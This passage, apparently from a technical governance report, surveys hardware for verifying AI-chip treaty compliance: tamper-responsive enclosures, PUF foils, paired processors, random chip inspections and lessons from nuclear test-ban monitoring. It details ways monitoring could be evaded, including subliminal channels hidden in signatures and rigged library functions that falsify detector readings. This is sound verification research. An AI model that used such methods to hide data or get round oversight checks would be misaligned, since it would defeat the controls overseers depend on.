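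The laboratories may also be careless or dishonest. Flashbots proposes including some chips that should fail inspection, to test whether the laboratories report them. The organisers would record the public keys of these decoys beforehand, so that nobody could later mistake them for a real attack. A laboratory might also falsely report a Trojan to embarrass the manufacturer. Such a claim is hard to disprove, because inspection destroys the chip and the images can't be tied to its identity. Technicians from both sides would have to dismantle each chip together, or image another one from the same batch before accusing anyone.

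Inspectors could use measurements that factories already take during production instead of dismantling more finished chips. *ML-enabled assured microelectronics manufacturing* (Jacob, Damoulakis and colleagues, 2021) describes a patented method that builds three-dimensional images from these measurements and compares them with images derived from the chip's layout. Inspectors would still have to trust the instruments, which a rival would normally operate in its own factory.

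### One processor from each bloc

States that won't share a factory might prefer Aarne and Petrie's two-processor device. It contains one guarantee processor from each bloc and locks if their outputs differ. Both processors follow the same specification, and all data passes through both. Hashing suits this arrangement because two correct processors always produce the same hash from the same input. The two would have to agree separately on anything random, such as when to take snapshots.

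Aarne and Petrie think the extra cost would be tolerable, for example if security rose from 5 to 10 per cent of the AI chip's cost. Countries outside both blocs could rely on the device too, provided they trusted the blocs not to collude. But both processors could produce the same wrong result if the specification contains a mistake, or if both manufacturers licensed the same compromised block from another company. An ordinary fault in either processor would also lock the device, and each bloc would be inclined to blame the other's processor.

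*Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) proposes pairing an advanced chip from an untrusted factory with a slower chip from a trusted one, because a trusted chip doing all the work may be orders of magnitude slower or more expensive. The advanced chip does the computation and produces a mathematical proof that the result is correct, and the trusted chip checks the proof. Each state could make its own checker in an old domestic factory. For weight commitments, though, the proof would show only that the hash matches the data the chip received. It wouldn't show that those data were the weights in use, or prevent the chip from leaking them. Producing the proof also takes much more computation than hashing alone.

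A matched pair of processors needs a comparator to check that their outputs agree, and whoever builds it could make the second processor useless. An American comparator could always report a match and pass on whatever the American processor produced. It could also report a false mismatch and lock a Chinese data centre. Each bloc could add its own comparator, but whichever came last on the wire could change the message after the other had approved it.

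The comparator can at least be simple enough for both sides to inspect every gate. Checking whether two 256-bit hashes are equal takes only several hundred gates, and the two sides could make the circuit with features large enough to photograph easily. If the device only reports hashes, the verifier could also ask each processor for a separate signature and compare the hashes itself, so a comparator that falsely reported a match would not help a forger. The device would still need a comparator to control the AI chip, or to stop either processor from sending out something other than a hash.

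Aarne and Petrie leave the details of the comparator open but say that it would need a secure enclosure that both sides trust. Otherwise the prover, which houses the device, could rewire it to bypass the comparison. They suggest nesting several enclosures, with each bloc designing and producing its own.

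## Enclosures that reveal or respond to tampering

The prover has physical access to a monitoring chip once it has been delivered, even if both blocs helped design it and inspectors followed it through the factory, so the proposals put the chip in an enclosure. Some enclosures are tamper-evident, meaning that a break-in leaves traces an inspector can find later. Others are tamper-responsive, with sensors that detect a break-in and make the device erase its keys or disable itself.

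If a treaty only requires chips to report what they did, Petrie and Aarne think tamper evidence is enough, provided nobody could tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed. A covert adversary that expects an inspection within a month has good reason to leave the seals alone. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes cheap enclosures, guards and unannounced inspections for the same reason, because such an adversary loses if it is caught once. This approach depends on inspectors visiting the site, and they find the damage only after it has happened.

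For some purposes, evidence of tampering comes too late. A prover that breaks a seal and steals the device key can sign false records for that chip until somebody revokes the key. Evidence also doesn't deter a government that has stopped caring about exposure. Suppose the chips have controls that keep them out of training runs above an agreed size. A government that decided to leave the treaty could open every enclosure in a week, remove the controls and start training. Petrie and Aarne call this an overt adversary, and say that holding it to a promise about future use requires an enclosure that permanently disables the chip before the controls can be removed.

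### Seals and cameras

Commercial devices already use simple tamper protection. Entrust's *Physical Security* describes the nShield Edge, a small device for storing keys whose inner module is set in epoxy resin inside a case with a security seal. The resin resists tampering and would show damage, but an inspector can't see it through the case, so only the seal provides visible evidence of tampering. Treaty inspectors would have the same difficulty with anything inside a closed server.

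Petrie and Aarne expect that the seals and round-the-clock cameras inspectors use to monitor nuclear material would be fairly simple to adapt. They mention that some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, but doubt that anyone could do this to a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators unnoticed. Most data centres already have cameras, but these belong to the prover, who could edit the footage. The talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* proposes tamper-evident cameras that third parties could access, combined with attestation from the machines. The prover would presumably want to control where the cameras point, since they could also film screens and staff.

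*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, describes a system that relies more on people than on devices. The system requires guards, access controls and inspections to make sure equipment is wired correctly, and it does not depend on seals or signing keys alone for protection.

### Meshes and radio waves

A responsive enclosure needs sensors that cover its whole surface. The usual sensor is a mesh, a thin conductor that winds back and forth through the walls. A circuit inside measures the conductor's electrical resistance or capacitance (its ability to store charge) and triggers the response if the value changes, as it does when a drill cuts or displaces the conductor. Petrie and Aarne would add sensors for lasers, radiation, voltage disturbances and sudden temperature changes. They also suggest spreading the sensors out and letting each one trigger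 the response independently, so that an attacker can't disable them all at a single point.

The sensors must keep working when the power is off, including during shipping from the factory, so the enclosure needs a battery. If the device keeps its keys when the battery runs down, an attacker can simply wait for the sensors to stop working, but if it erases them, spare devices left too long in storage will lose their keys.

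A mesh has to fit closely around the parts it protects. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) describes a way to monitor the inside of a whole computer instead. One antenna in the case transmits a signal and another receives it. The signal bounces off everything inside, so the received signal depends on the contents and changes if an object intrudes. A monitor compares each measurement with a reference recorded in a trusted place and raises an alarm if they differ too much. Owners can fit the system to existing machines and record a new reference after a repair.

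Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) reported the most detailed test since then in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*. They drilled 250 holes in the lid of a working desktop computer and used a robot to push a 0.3-millimetre-thick metal needle 20 millimetres into each one. With a signal 7 gigahertz wide, the system detected the needle every time. Radio regulations restrict signals that wide, so they also tried one 20 megahertz wide, and at one frequency the system missed 77 per cent of the insertions.

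To recover some of the lost sensitivity, the researchers put a panel of 64 electronically switchable reflectors inside the case. Random reflector settings at the same frequency gave miss rates between 36 and 70 per cent. The researchers found they could choose good settings without knowing anything about the attack, and that the panel also made the system less sensitive to the computer's own fans.

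The reflectors address another weakness that would matter under a treaty. The 2021 design assumed that an attacker could not predict the fingerprint, but an attacker might transmit a false signal to the receiver, or build a copy of the machine and practise on it. A prover with thousands of identical servers already has copies to practise on. Practising on a copy helps much less if the reflectors change to settings the attacker doesn't know.

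These results don't yet show that the method would work in an AI data centre. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues set the alarm threshold at the largest deviation they had measured with the needle outside, so the experiment could not produce false alarms and can't be used to estimate how many there would be over several years. Their measuring instrument stood outside the case. They also tested only a metal needle, a limitation that Petrie and Aarne had noted in the earlier prototype. A prover might also object to installing a radio transmitter inside servers that hold its most valuable models.

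### Keys made from the enclosure

A physically unclonable function (PUF) turns tiny manufacturing differences in an object into a secret number that can serve as a key. Many chips contain a PUF based on their memory cells, but O'Gara and colleagues point out that this kind doesn't protect the rest of the chip from tampering. But if the object is the enclosure, damaging it also damages the key.

*Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (Maringer and Hiller, 2025) studies a foil that wraps around a circuit board and contains two layers of electrodes between two layers of shielding. When the device starts, a circuit inside measures the capacitances between the electrodes and calculates a key from them. The device can use this key to encrypt its other secrets, including its device key, so it doesn't have to store any of them in readable form while it is switched off. An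 attacker who drills through the foil changes many of the capacitances, so at the next start the circuit calculates the wrong key and the secrets stay unreadable.

This needs no battery, a considerable advantage for 100,000 devices that may spend months in crates or warehouses. The verifier can also check the enclosure remotely. If the device can still sign a fresh random number, either its enclosure was intact when it last started or someone has obtained the key by other means.

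The capacitances also drift with temperature, humidity and age. An error-correcting code compensates for small changes, and designers aim for a chance of failure below one in a million, or even one in a billion. But a code that corrects for drift may also mask a small hole. Maringer and Hiller calculate how many capacitances, or cells, a foil needs to be both reliable and secure. In one practical scenario with three bits from each cell, a foil needs at least 459 cells for a 128-bit security level, at which an attacker would need around 2^128 guesses. They show that 1,400 cells are enough if the attack destroys 18 or 36 per cent of the measurements, depending on what the attacker can read. These results are theoretical and don't come from attacks on real foils. The analysis also shows that an existing implementation must either leak information through the correction data it stores or be insecure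 in some other way.

Petrie and Aarne list further limitations. Deriving the key can take seconds, but some attacks require a response within milliseconds, so a running device also needs active sensors. The key also has to pass through the chip's circuits, where an attacker might read it, unless designers make those circuits impossible to reach without destroying the foil. The method is also poor at preventing use of the chip after a break-in. Designers could encrypt the AI chip's firmware with the enclosure's key so that the chip won't run once the enclosure is breached. But an attacker could restart all its chips with a single unencrypted copy of the firmware, which one employee of the manufacturer could leak.

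### Erasing keys and disabling chips

Petrie and colleagues propose that a flexHEG device respond to tampering by wiping all secrets from both the AI chip and the guarantee processor, not only the key that signs reports. O'Gara and colleagues suggest deleting a key that the AI chip needs to start, and note that some commercial security devices already erase keys to protect themselves.

A tamper response that erases only the signing key suits a reporting treaty well. The chip can still compute, but it can no longer sign records, and the verifier can ask to inspect it. The device should keep its log of hashes. Otherwise, a prover that had finished a forbidden run could deliberately trigger a tamper sensor to destroy the evidence, then claim it was an accident. Hashes reveal very little, so the device has no need to erase them, and copies on the verifier's server would survive anyway.

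Petrie and Aarne describe three additions that could disable a chip in response to tampering. Capacitors, which engineers could add to existing products, would destroy critical components with excess voltage. A chip maker could instead build in thousands or millions of antifuses, tiny links that a high voltage connects permanently, and design the chip to fail once they connect. Reactive materials, a more experimental option, would burn the chip. A speaker at the 2025 BSides Las Vegas security conference argued that physical destruction gives a stronger guarantee than erasing keys and claimed to have demonstrated it on an AI-type processor using ordinary industrial parts.

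*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes placing thousands of small security blocks throughout future AI chips. Each block would check separately that the chip has current permission to operate, so an attacker would have to defeat a great many blocks instead of a single, obvious disabling circuit. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of chips that self-destruct when opened as medium and estimate that they are one to five years away.

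The prover has reason to fear all of these. China has accused Nvidia of hiding backdoors in its chips, and the verifier would be openly asking China to accept a mechanism that can ruin them. A hidden command or a faulty sensor could trigger the mechanism. If a key-erasing enclosure responds to a false alarm, inspectors can examine the device and certify a new key, but if a self-destructing enclosure does, the prover loses the chip.

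### Heat, repairs and false alarms

Most experience with responsive enclosures comes from small security devices that produce little heat, but an Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) identifies cooling and fast connections between chips as the main conflicts with sealing AI hardware, since both have to cross the enclosure wall.

The wall could go between the chip and its cooling plate, but it would have to be very thin and conduct heat very well. If the wall also encloses the cooling plate, air or liquid must pass through it. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing air through a metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path for a probe, and using radio sensing to detect changes in the foam. For liquid cooling, the coolant inside could circulate in a closed loop and transfer its heat to a second loop at the wall, so no pipe would run from outside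 to the chip.

The position of the wall also determines which data the device must encrypt, because an attacker could tap or alter anything that leaves the enclosure unencrypted. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic on an H100's fast links to other chips would take about 3 per cent of the chip's computing power. If the wall enclosed the processor but not its memory, encrypting the memory traffic would take about 11 per cent. O'Gara and colleagues warn of weak points inside the package, where separate pieces of silicon for processing and memory connect.

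Larger enclosures avoid some of these difficulties. An enclosure the size of a standard server tray or rack would need less adaptation to a particular chip and could reach data centres sooner. But replacing failed hardware would mean reopening the sealed enclosure, which operators would want to avoid. If one AI chip in a hundred failed each year, a rack of 72 would have a 52 per cent chance of at least one failure that year. Operators could include spare chips and leave broken ones in place. Petrie and Aarne think this is easier in Nvidia's 72-chip racks, where the chips connect through central switches, than in Google's grids of AI chips, where one failure disrupts the routes between the others. An attacker who opens a large enclosure also gains access to every chip in it.

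Even rare false alarms add up across a data centre. If each of 100,000 enclosures gave one false alarm a century, there would be about 1,000 a year, or nearly three a day. If every device restarted once a day, PUF foils that failed once in a million restarts would give about 37 wrong keys a year, while a rate of one in a billion would give one every 27 years. Inspectors who saw frequent false alarms would also come to expect innocent explanations, and a prover could hide a real break-in among the false alarms. Less sensitive sensors would give fewer false alarms but miss smaller intrusions.

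Petrie and Aarne guess that a cost increase of 1 to 2 per cent from these measures would be acceptable in typical cases, 5 per cent if regulations required them, and 20 per cent with high-level political support.

### What the certificates cover

The best-known test of such enclosures is FIPS 140, a US government standard for devices that protect cryptographic keys. For the highest of its four levels, level 4, an accredited laboratory checks that the device detects penetration of its enclosure from any direction and immediately erases its unprotected keys. The laboratory also checks that extreme voltages and temperatures don't compromise the device.

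In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with this rating, all sold by IBM or Private Machines. One of them, the ENFORCER SRX1, works with HashiCorp's key-management software, and HashiCorp lists it as the first cloud-ready server certified at level 4 under FIPS 140-2, an older version of the standard. NIST, the US standards agency, had scheduled all FIPS 140-2 certificates to move to a historical list in September 2026, so the count may have changed.

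A level 4 certificate is good evidence that an enclosure works against known attacks in a laboratory, but it doesn't show that the enclosure would withstand a state with a large budget and several identical devices to practise on. HashiCorp claims that unauthorised parties can't reach the server's data even with physical access. Petrie and Aarne found no public break of either company's current devices, but think nation-state attackers can probably defeat the best enclosures available. Cambridge researchers extracted keys from an older IBM device in 2001, though they did so through its software and left the enclosure intact.

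The two companies publish little about their tamper defences. Secrecy is common in this field because attackers have more of an advantage against hardware than against good encryption. That secrecy would be hard to maintain under a treaty. If the United States supplied enclosures for Chinese data centres, Chinese engineers would want to know everything inside them before installing them, and would then know which defences they had to defeat to tamper with them.

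Petrie and Aarne describe the cost of defeating each additional enclosure, once an attacker has learned how, as difficult to estimate. For a treaty, that cost may matter more than whether the first attack succeeds. Altering 5,000 devices in a year would occupy almost 100 specialist laboratories if each device took a laboratory a week, but only three technicians if each device took an hour.

O'Gara and colleagues think the short life of AI hardware offers some protection. Accelerators last about three years, and companies may upgrade every two. If each generation fixes the weaknesses of the last, attackers have to start again. This assumes that defenders know about the weaknesses, and a state that discovered one would try to keep it secret.

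Ordinary server hardware offers much less protection. In 2025 researchers recovered attestation keys from server processors to which they had physical access. Intel and AMD responded that their security features are not designed to withstand such attacks. When Petrie and Aarne reviewed Nvidia's confidential computing, the protected mode behind its attestation reports, that same year, Nvidia also did not claim that it could resist sophisticated physical tampering. Cloud customers can accept this exclusion, but under a treaty the owner of the servers is the prover, so attestation from a processor without a protective enclosure would be weak evidence.

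Evidence about enclosures made for AI accelerators is thinner. Cankaya and colleagues cite Happel (2026), which is not a study but the website of TamperSec, a company that develops such enclosures. In 2024, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* described the evidence of practical success as limited. The radio experiments and the theory of PUF foils have since added to that evidence, but neither involved a rack of AI chips at full power.

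### How many chips to inspect

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes that inspectors examine a random sample of chips instead of every enclosure. For each chip, they check that the serial number matches the one they asked for, that the hashes on the chip match the training transcripts the prover has reported, and that nobody has tampered with the logging. They can visit the data centre or have the servers brought to a neutral site with their storage drives removed. Provers who don't want foreign inspectors in their buildings may prefer the neutral site.

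A serial number alone is not enough to identify a chip, because the prover could copy it onto an untouched chip and present that one instead. Scher and Thiergart propose tying each chip's identity to a private key or a physical unclonable function (PUF). Inspecting chips soon after they are selected would also leave the prover less time to swap them.

Shavit's formula gives s, the number of chips to inspect in every monitoring period of Tm days. In two parts, it is:

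s ≥ (Tm / T) × log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

q = (H / (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × Tm))

Here p is the verifier's target probability of catching a forbidden run, and q is the chance that a randomly chosen chip contains evidence of it. H is the number of calculations that makes a run "large", a is the number one chip can do in a day, and T is the length of the run in days. Dividing H by a × T gives the smallest number of chips that could complete such a run, and dividing that by C, the number of chips the prover owns, gives their share of the total. The last bracket is the chance that a chip taking an average of f snapshots a day has taken at least one in T days.

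In one of Shavit's examples, a prover owns 100,000 H100s and uses some of them for a 30-day run of about 10^25 calculations. The run needs at least 3,800 chips, or 3.8 per cent of the total. With a snapshot every ten days on average, 95 per cent of those chips will hold at least one, so q, the share of all the prover's chips that hold a snapshot from the run, is about 3.6 per cent. To catch the run with 90 per cent probability, the verifier has to inspect about 63 chips a month, or roughly 770 a year. A run one-thirtieth of that size would require more than 24,000.

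The first H calculations are within the rules, so Shavit counts only snapshots from later in the run. The guarantee therefore applies to runs of at least twice the limit. A government could also spread a run across several companies, with each contributing only a small share of its chips. Inspectors would then have to treat all the companies' chips as a single stock. For 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimates 232,000 inspections a year. At 1,000 inspections per inspector, that would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 at the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021.

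If the verifier ignores snapshots and looks only for tampering, the number of random inspections it needs depends on the share of chips altered. Suppose the prover has 100,000 chips and has altered 5 per cent of them. The chance that n random inspections all miss the altered chips is 0.95^n, which falls below 5 per cent at n = 59. If the prover has altered only 0.1 per cent, or 100 chips, the verifier needs about 3,000 inspections for the same 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

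| Altered chips among 100,000 | Inspections for a 95% chance of finding one | Chance that 3,000 inspections find one |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 59 | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 | About 300 | Almost 100% |
| 100 | About 3,000 | 95% |
| 10 | About 26,000 | 26% |
| 1 | 95,000 | 3% |

As at the factory, inspectors may overlook an altered chip. If they notice only half of the altered chips they examine, they need 119 inspections instead of 59 in the 5 per cent case. Tamper-evident enclosures help because a torn foil is much easier to recognise than a few changed connections inside a chip.

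Random inspection, like sampling at the factory, therefore finds mass tampering but may miss a single altered chip. Even 3,000 inspections a year over a three-year hardware life would have only about a 9 per cent chance of finding that chip. One device may be enough to steal a model, so to prevent theft the verifier would have to rely on the enclosure erasing its keys before anyone could use them.

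## What nuclear treaty monitoring learned about equipment on a rival's territory

Arms controllers have faced a version of this problem for about half a century. To check a ban on nuclear tests, a state would like seismometers on its rival's soil, near the test sites. The rival (called the host in this literature, and corresponding to the prover) can dig around the instrument, cut its cable and copy everything it sends. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, spent years working on the data from such stations. The monitoring state needed to know that the host hadn't forged or altered the readings, and the host needed to know that the station wasn't sending anything besides the readings.

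Physical protection was fairly simple. Engineers would put the seismometers in a steel tube, lower it into a borehole and fill the hole with concrete. Seismometers sensitive enough to detect a distant explosion can also detect someone drilling towards them. A chip that hashes weights would need separate sensors, such as a mesh or a foil, to detect tampering.

### Who should hold the station's key

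The simplest design gives the station and the monitoring state the same secret key. In an example from Simmons (1985), *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, the station adds 16 zeros to a 48-bit reading and encrypts all 64 bits together. The monitoring state decrypts the message and accepts it if it ends in 16 zeros. If the host makes up an encrypted message without the key, the chance that the monitoring state will accept it is one in 65,536.

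But the host can't read the message either, so it can't tell whether the message contains seismic readings or stolen secrets. Having the key would let the host read the message, but also forge one. The compromise was to use a new key for each message and give it to the host just after the message had gone out. Until then the host had to trust the sender, which Simmons thought might be an unacceptable risk if the message was very long.

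Public-key cryptography removed the wait because the station encrypts with a secret key and the host receives a matching, decrypt-only key in advance. The host can stop every message at the border, read it, and pass it on only if it contains the expected reading.

This still might not convince a third country. If the monitoring state knew the station's secret key, it could forge data showing an explosion and accuse the host. A state embarrassed by a genuine record could disown it by claiming that an official with access to the key had defected. One proposal was to have the instrument generate its own key after both sides had sealed it, so that no official would ever have the key. But one side would still have built the instrument, and the other would suspect that it had hidden functions.

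By 1988 Simmons believed he had a complete technical solution. In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, he chains two or more authentication channels contributed by different parties. Each party needs to trust only the part it contributed, and nobody can forge a reading undetected unless all the parties collude. If one state publishes its key or claims to have lost it, the others can still rely on theirs. Everyone can read the data at all times. This resembles threshold signing in which every holder must sign, except that it applies to each reading instead of to a chip's certificate.

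Simmons assumes, however, that the instrument works and that any cheating is done by manipulating the data. This is reasonable for a seismometer set in concrete, but for a weight commitment it leaves out the most likely attack, since every party would sign a false hash produced by malicious firmware.

### Messages hidden inside signatures

A host that decrypts every message and finds the agreed reading may still be passing on secrets. Simmons imagined that the station's builders had secretly given it two encryption keys, chosen so that the host's key decrypts the output of either to the same reading. The station could then send a hidden 0 by using one key and a hidden 1 by using the other. Simmons called this a subliminal channel and showed that under reasonable conditions detecting it could be as hard as breaking the cipher.

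*The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) traces the discovery of these channels to 1978. The United States was considering a system that would let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos, without revealing which silos were full. The Soviet Union would have needed signatures that it could check and the Americans could not forge. Ten bits are enough to number 1,000 silos, so a rigged signing device might have revealed a target to Soviet planners by hiding its number in the signatures. The first channels held only a couple of bits, but a device could have spread the ten over several messages.

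It is less clear how serious the danger was. According to ScienceBlogs (2018), the US National Security Agency assumed that the method worked in theory but would have been easy to prevent in practice. One of the blog's readers doubted parts of the background story, and Simmons, writing about 20 years after the discovery, no longer understood some of his own notes.

Later signature schemes gave a cheat much more room. In one by Taher ElGamal, the signer has a secret key, u, and picks a fresh random number, r, for each signature. A toy version might use the public numbers 23 and 5, the secret key u = 7 and the message 11. The signature consists of two numbers, x and y. To get x, the signer raises 5 to the power r, divides by 23 and keeps the remainder. The signer then finds y from this equation, in which the two sides only have to leave the same remainder when divided by 22:

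11 = 7x + ry

The station normally draws r at random. A station rigged to send a hidden 3 sets r = 3 instead, which gives x = 10 and y = 17. This signature is valid. If the station encrypts its secrets before hiding them, the host can't tell the chosen r from a random one. But an accomplice who knows that u = 7 can put the other numbers into the equation and solve for r.

With keys of realistic length, the hidden message can be as long as the open one. But the accomplice has to know the signing key, and so could also forge the station's messages. Another paper by Simmons reported a similar channel in the US Digital Signature Algorithm, according to an abstract posted to the Cypherpunks mailing list (1993). By 1998, according to Simmons, the most popular signature schemes could conceal a couple of hundred bits.

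Weight commitments have the same weakness. The prover can check the outgoing message by recomputing each hash, but it can't check the signature this way. A signature could hide a couple of hundred bits, enough for an encryption key, and a state that had rigged the chip at the factory could also have kept the device key needed to read them. The prover would do better to insist on a scheme that allows only one valid signature per message, as some versions of RSA do, because the chip then couldn't hide data by varying which signature it produces. Desmedt's *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature* proposed systems that provably have no subliminal channel, and discussed treaty verification as an application.

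### How test-ban stations sign their data

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has not entered into force, because several countries whose ratification it requires haven't ratified it. Its monitoring network is running anyway, and 307 of the 321 facilities planned across 89 countries were collecting data in September 2025, according to the Seismological Society of America's *Seismologists Are at the Heart of the Next 30 Years*.

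Sandia's *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996) recommended public keys for a treaty with many members, because with a shared key, every country able to check a reading could also forge one. The treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, adopted the US Digital Signature Standard for its stations in 1999. It later judged the hash function and key length too weak, and proposed moving in stages to ECDSA, a newer related algorithm.

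Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes how monitoring stations protect their equipment and data. The equipment stands in a locked vault, cabinet or building with an intrusion switch, and the station reports the switch's position along with its data. A security token generates the station's keys, and a certificate authority receives the public key. The station signs each block of data, and data centres in Vienna and in member states check the signatures. If a signature fails, the Vienna centre doesn't use the data to detect events. Commands to the station, such as an order to calibrate, also need valid signatures.

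In April 2026 the CTBTO was teaching station operators to generate key pairs and install certificates, according to its *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*. Many operators work for institutes in the host country. Letting the prover generate keys unsupervised would be reckless under an AI treaty, but it is tolerable in the test-ban network because analysts also compare each station's signals with those from other stations. An explosion shakes the ground in many countries, so if a host edited its station's records, they would no longer match those of neighbouring stations. ECDSA signatures can also carry hidden data through a subliminal channel, but a seismometer holds few secrets that could leak this way.

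In *Methodology For Monitoring the Correctness Of the Transmission Of Data*, Mukhortova and Afonin reconsider shared keys for the tablets that inspectors would carry on site, because shared keys are faster. They would use shared keys for bulk operational data and reserve signatures for critical evidence, which an inspector might later deny having sent if it were unsigned.

Issuing the certificates takes a surprising amount of work. *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system*, a case study by Crawford and Chadwick from the early 2000s, describes an unnamed intergovernmental organisation that monitors the environment worldwide and whose member states distrust one another. A team at each station watches it generate its keys and sends the public key to a key centre in a signed message. Several operators there must approve the request before the certificate authority issues a certificate.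 The organisation had wanted to enforce this rule with threshold signing but found no practical version for the signature algorithm that several governments preferred, so it relied on administrative procedure instead. Some sensors underground or on the seabed couldn't produce a standard certificate request, so observers had to read out the sensors' raw public keys on site.

When Crawford and Chadwick wrote, a quarter to a third of the stations were sending signed data. Users who understood the system thought it worked but disliked the burden, while those who didn't understand it thought the effort was excessive. Crawford and Chadwick expected that mistakes might eventually become a greater threat than attacks. They also concluded that trust came mainly from the number of people, countries and stations involved, which the organisation already had before it began signing data.

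Sandia has since put similar protections into a family of small general-purpose monitors, which includes door switches, motion detectors, cameras and container monitors (Sandia National Laboratories, 2019). These monitors sign all data at the source, number every message and destroy their private key if they detect tampering. Another device, the Red Box, combines secret and public keys so that the host can review the data first. According to *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data*, the host can delete parts of the data without making the monitoring party doubt the rest. An AI company would want at least the right to review the data.

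### Measuring a warhead without seeing it

Seismic readings contain little that the host needs to hide, but the gamma rays from a warhead reveal details of its design. Specialists therefore have a separate name for each side's concern about equipment that measures warheads. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) defines authentication as the process by which the inspector gains confidence that the equipment works as expected and that nobody has tampered with it. (In computer security the word usually means checking a user's identity.) Certification is the process by which the host gains confidence that the equipment is safe to use near its weapons and doesn't store or transmit secrets.

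Certification makes authentication harder, because a host that takes a device apart to look for spying equipment also has a good opportunity to alter it. Under New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors who brought their own equipment had to send it, or copies of it, to the host country 30 days before an inspection. The host could spend eight hours examining and partly dismantling the devices with the inspectors present, and it stored them between uses.

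The equipment was correspondingly simple and could only count neutrons, mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear. Inspectors authenticated it by checking that it responded to a calibration source, and did little or nothing to look for tampering in its software. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that inspectors across nuclear arms control have relied heavily on looking, counting and using tape measures. The strongest verification systems have had no known major failures, according to Baker, but their inspectors mostly did not have to trust complicated electronics.

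Inspectors would need an information barrier to learn more about a warhead without learning its design. This is a device that takes a detailed measurement and reveals only a yes or no. The Trusted Radiation Identification System, which Sandia developed around 2000, measures an object's gamma rays with a sodium iodide detector and compares them with a template recorded from an object that both sides accept as genuine. Vavrek and colleagues note that it has measured real nuclear weapons. This shows that the instrument works on real weapons, but a foreign inspector would still have to trust a device built in the United States.

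The UK–Norway Initiative, which began in 2007, studied how inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons could follow the dismantling of a warhead. In a 2009 exercise the two countries swapped roles, with Norwegians playing the nuclear power and Britons the inspectors, and used cobalt-60 in place of plutonium. They also jointly designed an information barrier simple enough for both sides to understand. The project showed that a nuclear-armed state can work with another country on this without giving away weapon secrets. But Britain and Norway are NATO allies, so neither had much reason to plant a backdoor in the shared device.

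In 2019 the physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser described a device that relies less on goodwill. They built their information barrier around the 6502, the 1975 processor used in the Apple II computer. Its makers could hardly have planned a backdoor for a warhead inspection decades later. It has only a few thousand transistors, which enthusiasts have already photographed and mapped. The prototype could record gamma rays and compare them with a stored template, so even a processor this slow is adequate. But a state could still put modern circuits into an old-looking package, and inspectors would have to examine the memory chips and the detector's electronics just as carefully.

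### One device to use and one to take apart

Random selection lets inspectors check a device without opening the one that measures the warhead. The host supplies two identical devices. The inspector chooses one at random for the measurement and takes the other home to dismantle. The host keeps the used device, which may have stored secret information about the warhead.

A single altered device escapes dismantling half the time if there are two devices and one time in ten if there are ten, the same odds as with the scrambled copies in Aumann and Lindell's protocol. If it escapes, the cheating succeeds and nobody ever opens the altered device. A host that distrusts the inspector's equipment can also take one away to dismantle, and both sides can do this if there are at least three devices.

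The method fails if every device has the same flaw and inspectors can't recognise it, however many devices they dismantle. Imaging a chip, for example, can miss a cell that looks like the intended one but behaves differently. The host could also put the same dormant function in every device and later activate it with a signal to the chosen one. Each side must make its choice after the other has finished handling the devices, and both must watch the chosen device until the measurement is over, or someone could swap it. Constant watching is practical for a measurement that takes an afternoon, but a monitoring chip would spend years in the prover's data centre.

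Vavrek and colleagues describe authentication as an open problem despite much work on simple hardware, clear software and field trials. The possible attacks are numerous, differ between systems and are hard to list. The host may have a state's resources, a strong motive and time alone with the equipment, so Vavrek and colleagues assume it can defeat most seals, locks and passwords undetected. Comparing hashes of the source code can't reveal a change to the hardware, the firmware or an outside library the program uses.

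They demonstrated this on their own detector. They left the measuring program unchanged but replaced two functions in numpy, a widely used library it calls. In one attack, the false code waits until the expected time of the inspection, then duplicates a tenth of the gamma rays recorded. A warhead missing a tenth of its gamma-emitting material then gives nearly the right reading. A host that repeated this with many warheads could build up a secret stockpile.

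Vavrek and colleagues propose testing the equipment with random inputs. Before handing it over, the inspector runs it through a secret sequence of settings, some of them abnormal, and records the results. After the measurement, the inspector gets the equipment back, repeats the sequence and compares the two sets of results. Radioactive decay is random, so two runs never match exactly, even without tampering. The researchers therefore take the two counts in each of 1,024 energy channels, square their difference, divide it by their sum, and average the results across channels. The average is close to 1 if the runs differ only by chance, and much larger if something has changed. The test detected both kinds of tampering they tried.

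A hashing chip would be easier to test in this way, because the same input always gives the same hash, so a single mismatch would reveal a problem. But random inputs would almost never trigger a dormant Trojan. Inspectors would also want to run the tests outside the prover's control, but the prover may refuse to let a chip that has read its weights leave the building.

### Data centres compared with test sites

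Weight hashing combines the harder parts of both nuclear problems. The hashing device reads secrets and must reveal almost nothing about them, like a warhead detector, and it stays on the host's territory for years, like a seismic station.

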